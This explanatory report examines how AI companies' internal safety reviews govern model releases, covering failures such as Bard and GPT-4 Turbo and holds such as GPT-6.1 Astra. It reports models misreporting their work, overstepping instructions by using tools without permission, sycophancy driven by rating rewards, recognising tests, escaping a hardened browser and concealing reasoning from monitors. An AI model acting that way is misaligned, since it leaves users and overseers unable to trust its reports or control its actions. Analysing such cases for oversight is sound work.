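According to METR, company safety policies commonly include accountability, conditions for halting development and a procedure for updates, though each policy is distinct. The policies differ widely in who can veto a release.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can go to general release only after the appropriate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. The company gave examples of such bodies, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but did not say which would decide a given release. If a launch were delayed for lack of approval, an outsider could not tell which body had yet to approve it.

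Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta said it would not release a model it rated high risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical, unless it could bring the risk down. Under Microsoft's framework from the same month, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. Staff have to argue, among other things, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A reviewer who thinks a model is dangerous can therefore lose to a colleague who thinks it is valuable, even if both have read the test results correctly.

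xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies more on numbers. One criterion for deployment is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons. The company assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but names nobody whose approval a launch needs. A numerical limit has the advantage that a chief executive can't talk it round in a meeting. It offers no protection against a danger that the test does not measure, and somebody still chooses the questions.

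The table lists the formal powers of reviewers and boards. Companies often revise their rules, so each row gives the version's date. The 2025 entries may differ from the rules in force in December 2026.

| Company and text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | If nobody acts | Must it publish refusals? | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025, undertakings of October 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Safety and Security Committee | A High-level model waits for a finding on its safeguards; the committee's own default is unclear | No | OpenAI can change the framework; it gave the undertakings to two attorneys general |
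| Anthropic (May 2025, with the revision of February 2026) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers | Pause until safeguards were ready; no automatic pause since February 2026 | No | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance body, such as one of its councils | Not named | A model at a critical level waits | No | Not named |
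| Meta (February 2025) | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Not named | The model waits for approval | No | Not named |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not named | A high-risk model waits for approval | No | Microsoft, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not stated | No | Not named |

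The column on refusals varies least because none of the six companies committed to telling the public when a reviewer or board had stopped a model. Outsiders learned from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit that OpenAI's committee had formally asked for delays.

### How secure the powers are

A company can reorganise the staff around a reviewer without changing the reviewer's formal power. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but it did not dispute that separate leaders now handled separate risks. Nothing in the Preparedness Framework prevents such a reorganisation. It might improve the work if specialists sit closer to the engineers, but it could also leave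 the Safety Advisory Group with several partial assessments and nobody responsible for combining them.

Employees who bring evidence to a gate also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they wrote to the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group as the bodies responsible for safety oversight. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, the company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whatever the cause, a committee with no staff of its own depends heavily on employees willing to bring it bad news, and the managers who can dismiss those employees answer to the executives whose launch is under review.

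Companies can also revise their own rules. Anthropic's board could remove the promise to pause by following its own procedure, and OpenAI can replace the Preparedness Framework in the same way. A rule is more likely to last if someone outside the company has a say in changing it. By that standard, the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release is probably the most secure in the table, because OpenAI promised it to two attorneys general, who could object if it were removed. But its exact terms are in a contract that the public cannot read.

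## Releases that internal reviews did not stop

Between 2022 and 2025, several AI products reached the public although reviewers had objected, had not finished their work or had no rule that would let them object. Reporters, former employees and, in one case, the company itself have described how this happened. The reviews failed in four ways:

- Bypass: the company releases a product that has not passed a gate that applied to it.
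- Misinformation: the people who could refuse get a false or incomplete account, so they see nothing to refuse.
- Overruling: reviewers object, and someone with more authority goes ahead anyway.
- Missing criteria: reviewers have doubts, but no rule makes such doubts a ground for stopping a launch.

A stronger veto would help a committee that executives keep overruling, but a committee that does not know about a launch cannot veto it and needs a different remedy.

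### Bard

Google released Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, to some users on 21 March 2023. Earlier that month, two of the employees who reviewed the company's AI products had recommended blocking the launch. The people involved disagree about what happened to that recommendation.

The pressure to release began in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when Google's leaders declared a competitive "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) carried Bloomberg's account, which drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. That December, Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her team that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored its products on their readiness for the public, and still required 100 per cent in areas such as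 child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, instead of 99. Lowering a pass mark in this way lets a product that would have failed pass without executives having to overrule anyone.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, also met the research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Gennai attended the meeting, and in a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she gave her staff the gist of Walker's message: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards, according to the newspaper's report, which appeared in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

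One employee who tried Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted a message urging colleagues not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. The two reviewers then submitted their formal risk evaluation, concluding that Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation to block the release and played down the severity of the risks.

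Gennai described her part differently, telling the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

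The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a document can list more risks than before while rating them as less severe and leaving out the advice not to launch. It is unclear from Gennai's published statements whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to block Bard. This matters because they overruled the reviewers if they knew, but otherwise could approve the launch without overruling anyone, much as NASA's top officials approved the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger unaware of engineers' objections.

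According to Gennai, the reviewers had no authority to veto the launch or even to recommend against it. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except in a few areas such as biometrics and products for children. Only the group of senior leaders could block the launch. They worked under a chief executive who had already made it a priority, so their approval added little independent scrutiny.

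Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. If so, the reviewers failed to stop the launch but may have narrowed it. That would count as a reversal only if Google had already decided on a wider launch, which neither report establishes. The reviewers may also have been wrong. Some people at Google thought the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

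Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine six weeks before Google launched Bard. Ethicists and other Microsoft employees had warned ten months before Bard's launch that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce the guidelines of its Office of Responsible AI. Ethics experts also said they could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to build the underlying system. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, replied that experts across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data.

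The Microsoft case is weaker evidence than the Bard case, because nobody has reported that a Microsoft reviewer formally recommended against the launch. But it shows how an executive could dismiss a warning without disputing its substance. In an internal email quoted by Communications Today, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems the company could fix later. A reviewer who objects to a launch date is unlikely to persuade an executive who reasons this way, unless the reviewer can show that the harm would be irreversible.

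### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a more formal check, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models and was supposed to approve them before release. People with inside knowledge have described three incidents in which a model was released without the board's prior approval or someone misreported what the board had decided.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before OpenAI had released the model and without the panel's approval. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had first denied the test and then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. This is the clearest bypass on record, because approval was required, the product reached users without it, and Microsoft eventually acknowledged the test.

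The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board, then the highest authority over the company, learned of the test by accident. As one director, Tasha McCauley, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised their investigation. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, says, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

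Because Microsoft ran the test, OpenAI's employees could have followed every internal rule and still not prevented it. When two companies can each release a model to users, an approval requirement works only if it binds both of them. It also needs someone to report breaches to people who can act on them, which in this case depended on one employee stopping a director on her way out.

In the second incident, in late 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In a similar account from the New Yorker investigation, retold in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*,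 Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

On these accounts, the panel may have worked, since it had withheld approval from two of the three enhancements. The misinformation weakened the directors' oversight, because they believed specialists had already cleared all three. A board that only checks whether someone else has done a review can be misled by one wrong sentence in a briefing. Toner uncovered the error by asking for paperwork, which any director could have done. Neither account establishes that OpenAI released those two enhancements without approval, so it would be wrong to count this as a bypass.

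Directors also complained about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The release would count as a bypass only if some rule required OpenAI to consult its directors, and nobody has pointed to one. The framework that gave the board an explicit right to reverse release decisions came more than a year later.

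### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The third incident concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The evidence came out mainly through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the competitor xAI, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video in May 2026 that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

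Accounts differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the panel. According to a brief summary by Tokenfeed, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure that the model went through the panel anyway. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had included the matter in a memo to the directors about Altman's honesty. He testified in October 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel and that his information had come from Murati.

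If Tokenfeed's version is right, the gate held because a senior executive doubted what she had heard and contacted the person who would know. If Molo is right, OpenAI bypassed it. In both versions, Murati received wrong information about whether the rule applied. Anyone who can decide whether a gate applies can exempt a launch without arguing about its safety. OpenAI's later rules give the Safety Advisory Group the final say on doubtful cases, so a verbal assurance from the chief executive would not be enough, at least on paper.

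David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, he was assuming that Molo's version was true, so his opinion is not evidence that it was. But his reasoning is sound, because when a company skips a review, nobody yet knows whether the model is harmless, and if it turns out to be, the company learns that it can skip reviews.

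### What the verdict left open

OpenAI won the case. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. The decision was based on the deadline for suing, so it did not settle whether anyone had skipped a safety review or lied about one. A ruling on the merits might not have settled that either, because Musk was suing for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

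The testimony therefore has to be judged on its own. Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Under cross-examination he described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also disputed or did not recall several events in the New Yorker investigation. These replies are too general to show what the panel had approved, and dated approval records would be better evidence than any witness's memory.

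Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley also testified to the jury about the November 2023 decision to dismiss Altman. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She believed OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure only if its leaders kept the board informed.

Some witnesses against Altman had reasons to dislike him or favour Musk. Murati now runs a competing company, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after trying to remove Altman, and Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which someone with a simple grudge would be unlikely to say.

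Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee called by Musk's side, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. She said that at the end of 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very capable AI. She also worried that the directors who joined after November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. Her testimony helps to explain why reviews might weaken, but it does not show that any particular launch skipped one.

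Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee that can halt releases, testified for the defence. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he said, adding that about 200 people worked on safety there. But he joined the board in August 2024, so his experience does not cover the Deployment Safety Board incidents.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's next major launch was GPT-4o, a model that could work with speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

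A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI had not cut corners on safety, although she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that they had completed the tests but that the schedule had been too tight, and that the company was rethinking its approach. So OpenAI did not skip the review, and nobody has reported that executives overruled a recommendation against release. The problem seems to have been a gap in OpenAI's safety framework, which set out the levels of risk that would prevent deployment but did not say how long testers must have to measure them.

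It is hard to tell whether the hurry affected the decision. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o as no more than a medium risk, which its framework allowed for release, and more weeks of testing might have led to the same rating. But testers with less time are less likely to find the techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The party invitations also matter because they showed the testers which result everyone expected before there were any results.

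OpenAI began releasing an update to the same model in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI conceded that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

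OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is unusual evidence because the company was describing a failure of its own review. The model update it covers combined several changes that had each looked helpful when tested alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to please them.

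Before launch, the new version did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who talked to it reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide a launch measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour included avoiding it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

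OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the testers' doubts, but the failure was more a lack of criteria than an overruled objection. The testers had reported an impression, apparently without recommending against the launch, and OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give impressions. The Safety Advisory Group would not have filled this gap, because the Preparedness Framework did not cover sycophancy.

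OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to weigh testers' impressions alongside the statistics and to add a trial phase for volunteers. The first promise matters most because it gives testers a rule to cite when they have no measurements to support their concerns. Someone must still decide when those concerns are strong enough to stop a release, and that person may also be responsible for the launch date.

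### How the cases came to light

The table sorts the cases by the kind of failure and shows how the public learned of each.

| Release | Gate | Kind of failure | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Deployment Safety Board | Bypass; OpenAI's directors were also uninformed | A former employee spoke out |
| GPT-4 enhancements, late 2022 | OpenAI's board, relying on the Deployment Safety Board | Misinformation | Insiders talked to journalists |
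| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines | Overruling of informal warnings; uneven enforcement | Leaks to reporters |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | A group of senior leaders | Overruling, and misinformation if the leaders never saw the recommendation | Leaks to reporters |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Deployment Safety Board | Misinformation; bypass disputed | A lawsuit |
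| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests under OpenAI's safety framework | Missing criteria (time for testing) | Leaks to reporters |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Pre-launch review of the update | Missing criteria (sycophancy) | Users noticed, then OpenAI explained |

The last column shows why readers cannot use this list to estimate how often reviews fail. Someone whose objection was overruled by executives knows it and may be angry enough to call a reporter, but a director who receives a false assurance may never find out. A missing criterion usually comes to light only if the product misbehaves in a way users can see, as ChatGPT did when it flattered them. If the April 2025 update had instead made the model slightly better at helping with a cyberattack, few users would have noticed. Misinformation and missing criteria may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

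Launches that a review stopped are even harder to see. If reviewers stop eight of the ten products they should stop, but reporters hear about both failures and only one of the eight successes, the catch rate appears to be 33 per cent instead of 80. The rate could also appear too high if a company publicises the launches it halts and doesn't disclose when it bypasses review.

OpenAI appears in most of the rows, partly because Musk's lawsuit forced its executives to testify and produce documents. No comparable trial has exposed release decisions at Anthropic, Meta or xAI, so their absence from the table is not evidence that their reviews worked better. Four of the seven cases date from late 2022 to November 2023, when companies were racing to respond to ChatGPT and had far fewer written rules than they do now. The cases are therefore better evidence of how reviews can fail than of how often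 they fail today.

The reports also do not establish that every one of these products was too dangerous to release. OpenAI is the only company to have conceded that it should have held back a release, its April 2025 update. Judging the others fairly would require the reviewers' original risk assessment, the limit the company had set beforehand and a record of what happened to users afterwards. Journalists obtained parts of the original risk assessment for Bard, but nobody has published all three for any release in the table.

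## Releases that companies stopped or held back themselves

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch within days or weeks. This is the clearest public case of a company stopping its own release over safety. OpenAI has also postponed two other models and dropped a planned ChatGPT feature, and Anthropic has withheld a model from the general public. In those cases it is harder to tell whether a safety objection overturned a settled plan.

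### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of that month. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the upgrade was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI wanted to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but scrapped the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to Zeff in an interview. OpenAI confirmed it publicly after the article appeared (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

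Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond its instructions, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other more serious. For example, a model asked to arrange a meeting might change a colleague's calendar without permission. The user could undo the change and tell the model to stop, but would have no reason to check if the model reported only that it had arranged the meeting.

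These faults come partly from an ability that customers want. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent, and an agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much overstepping was too much. Jain said the company had to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness", as quoted by Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But Fazl Barez told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying in scope, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the bar was.

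Deception is not one of the three dangers in the Preparedness Framework, so the bar may have come from somewhere else. It fits OpenAI's 2025 promise, made after it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, to let behavioural problems such as deception block a launch. It also fits the company's call for "a very high standard for alignment" in models with Critical hacking ability, which could do damage without anyone misusing them. Jain's comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests a simpler test, that a new model should not behave worse than the one it replaces. That test is easy to apply, but a badly behaved model could pass it if the previous release behaved just as badly.

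It is also unclear who decided to cancel. The news reports attribute the objection to researchers and the decision to OpenAI as a whole. The executives may have followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, taken Jain's advice before any formal review, or received an order from the board committee. The case is evidence of a strong veto if the committee forced the cancellation on unwilling executives. If the executives agreed with the researchers as soon as they saw the results, it shows only that bad results can persuade them, which offers less protection when they are eager to launch.

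Persuading them may have been easier than usual that month. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Altman was calling for a slowdown, Beaumont reported, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The company would have struggled to defend launching a model known to overstep. OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but that pause did not apply to a release.

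OpenAI also lost fairly little by refusing this model. It had not promised the public a date, and the objection did not affect the rest of its product line. GPT-6 Astra, then less than four weeks old, was still on sale, and the company also released cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's safety report for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), appeared on 26 October and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

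OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than they would have for an October launch. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that by OpenAI's figures the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the model also had stricter safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI warned might hinder some legitimate security research.

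It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the published safety results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. Such omissions mislead users in much the same way as GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI may have found the problem much milder in the new model, or it may have accepted some loss of honesty in exchange for other gains. The highlights of the results compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much it improved on the cancelled one.

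GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good score weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. Some early users had the opposite complaint, that the GPT-6.2 models declared tasks finished too soon. This resembles the laziness that Jain wanted to avoid. Tighter limits on scope could have caused it, but so could many other changes. According to Keverenge, OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

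Beaumont called OpenAI's September decision a delay, while Zeff and Ray described it as a cancellation. Cancellation is more accurate, because OpenAI dropped that version and turned to later ones. But for customers it was closer to a delay, since a replacement arrived within weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, and its written rules played a more visible part in that decision. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical hacking ability. It promised more safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model. The article described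 the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking.

By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. In tests the model broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. During a test built around publicly disclosed flaws, it found and used two that nobody had known about.

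The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement on 7 August. OpenAI's original launch date is not public, so the actual delay could be much shorter than 27 days. It could be longer only if OpenAI had already missed a launch date before 7 August. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", which implies that it had a schedule. This was therefore probably a delay, but only OpenAI's own records could confirm that it had set a launch date.

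The product also changed. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the separate filters around the model. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop an action the user has not authorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. When a business runs the model through its own software, the task stops. OpenAI applied this monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost".

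OpenAI narrowed access for the most dangerous work. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity, and other defenders were to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The staged general launch is weaker evidence of a reversal, because OpenAI may have planned it all along. Not every improvement came from the extra weeks, as OpenAI attributed the model's better alignment to several long-running projects.

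Of the cases here, GPT-6 Astra's comes closest to showing a formal gate at work. OpenAI cleared the model using the wording of the Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards. But it announced in the same statement that the model was rated Critical and that its safeguards were adequate, so outsiders never saw the rule block the launch of a model declared Critical. The statement also did not name the body that cleared the model.

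The rule against getting worse does not settle how to weigh one safety result against another, as OpenAI had to do with GPT-6 Astra. The model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating thoughts in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that such a decline matters more as models act more independently. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, and that the model broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for getting worse in other respects. The two decisions may be consistent, since monitors matter less if a model behaves better, but a reviewer could not have predicted either one from the rule.

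Holding back GPT-6 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because it delayed a new flagship. OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release timetables while both prepared to go public. OpenAI also took on the continuing burden of monitors that use computing power and interrupt legitimate work.

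### The open-weight model

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first model in years whose weights anyone could download. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". The launch had been planned for the following week, and he gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in early August, about three weeks late.

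This was clearly a delay to a settled release, and OpenAI had already postponed the model once. Samaa TV reported that, on the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, a large model said to beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. But OpenAI stood to lose little revenue, since people could run the open model on their own computers without paying. It mainly lost developers' goodwill and some of the attention that went to Moonshot.

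Altman's announcement mentioned extra tests but no failed test or formal refusal, so the delay looks more like an executive decision than the result of a formal release check. He had an unusually good reason for caution because OpenAI could not withdraw this model after launch, and a three-week wait is minor if it might prevent a permanent mistake. The same executives might not wait that long for a model they could later withdraw.

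### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI announced that from December 2025 it would let age-verified adults have sexually explicit text conversations with ChatGPT. It postponed this adult mode, then shelved it in March 2026 with no date for its return. Adult mode was a feature rather than a new model, but it has the best-documented internal opposition of these cases.

In January, OpenAI told its council of advisers on wellbeing and AI that it was pressing ahead with a plan to release an erotic chatbot. The members were "unanimous—and furious" in opposing it, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. One adviser warned that OpenAI might be creating a "sexy suicide coach". Their opposition did not stop the plan, so the council had no working veto at that point. OpenAI shelved the feature about two months later. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* summarises the Journal's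 account and the Financial Times' report on the decision to shelve the feature.

Employees and investors also worried about the risks to children, users' emotional dependence on the chatbot and whether the feature suited OpenAI's stated mission. They had no known veto over the release, but employees could leave and investors could withhold money. According to the Financial Times' sources, OpenAI had already delayed the release while people inside the company debated scrapping it. Engineering problems also slowed it. OpenAI had long trained its systems to avoid explicit material, and it would have had to retrain them and filter illegal content out of sexual datasets.

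A change in strategy best explains the timing. OpenAI dropped the adult mode alongside Sora, its video app, and moved resources to robotics and simulation. Parameter reported that ending Sora also ended a billion-dollar collaboration with Disney. Sora was not part of the dispute over erotica, so a change of priorities explains both decisions better than the advisers' objections do. The objections may still have mattered, because the debate helped keep the feature unreleased until the company's priorities changed. If OpenAI had launched it in December, shelving it in March would have taken it away from people who were using it.

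OpenAI delayed and then cancelled the adult mode after publicly promising it. But this is poor evidence that a safety objection can stop a launch the company still wants, since OpenAI apparently wanted this one less by March. By cancelling it, the company gave up whatever the feature would have earned and freed staff for other work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. Kobie wrote that the company "refused to publicly release" the model, which makes the decision sound like a veto. The reason was certainly safety. The model can find serious security flaws and exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). Apple was among the companies with access, and could use the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers did.

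Anthropic is not known to have scheduled a general release of the model and then abandoned it. The company introduced the model with restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so the available evidence suggests that it planned a narrow release and carried it out. If internal documents showed that Anthropic had first decided on a wider launch, the case would count as a narrowed release, and possibly a more costly one than any of OpenAI's.

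The restriction may have protected people as well as a late veto would have, without breaking any promises. It was also temporary, in the sense that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June 2026, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI and Google have also kept their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Once such programmes are routine, a company can decide who gets a dangerous ability long before it sets a launch date, so nobody has to stop a release at the last minute.

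### What each decision cost

The table sets the five cases side by side. The entries on cost are estimates, since neither company has published figures.

| Case | How late | Kind of reversal | What produced it | Main cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Days before a public launch | Delay of about three weeks | Apparently executive judgement | Developers' goodwill and attention |
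| Adult mode, shelved March 2026 | Three months after the promised month | Delay, then cancellation | Mainly strategy, after internal opposition | Possible revenue from the feature |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No general release known to be planned | None known | Company judgement about misuse | About two months of wider sales |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Original date not public | Probably a delay of up to four weeks, with narrower access for hacking work | Safeguards rule in the Preparedness Framework | Time against competitors, monitoring and interrupted work |
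| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Days or weeks before an internal date | Cancellation | Poor alignment results; deciding body not public | Several weeks without a more capable model |

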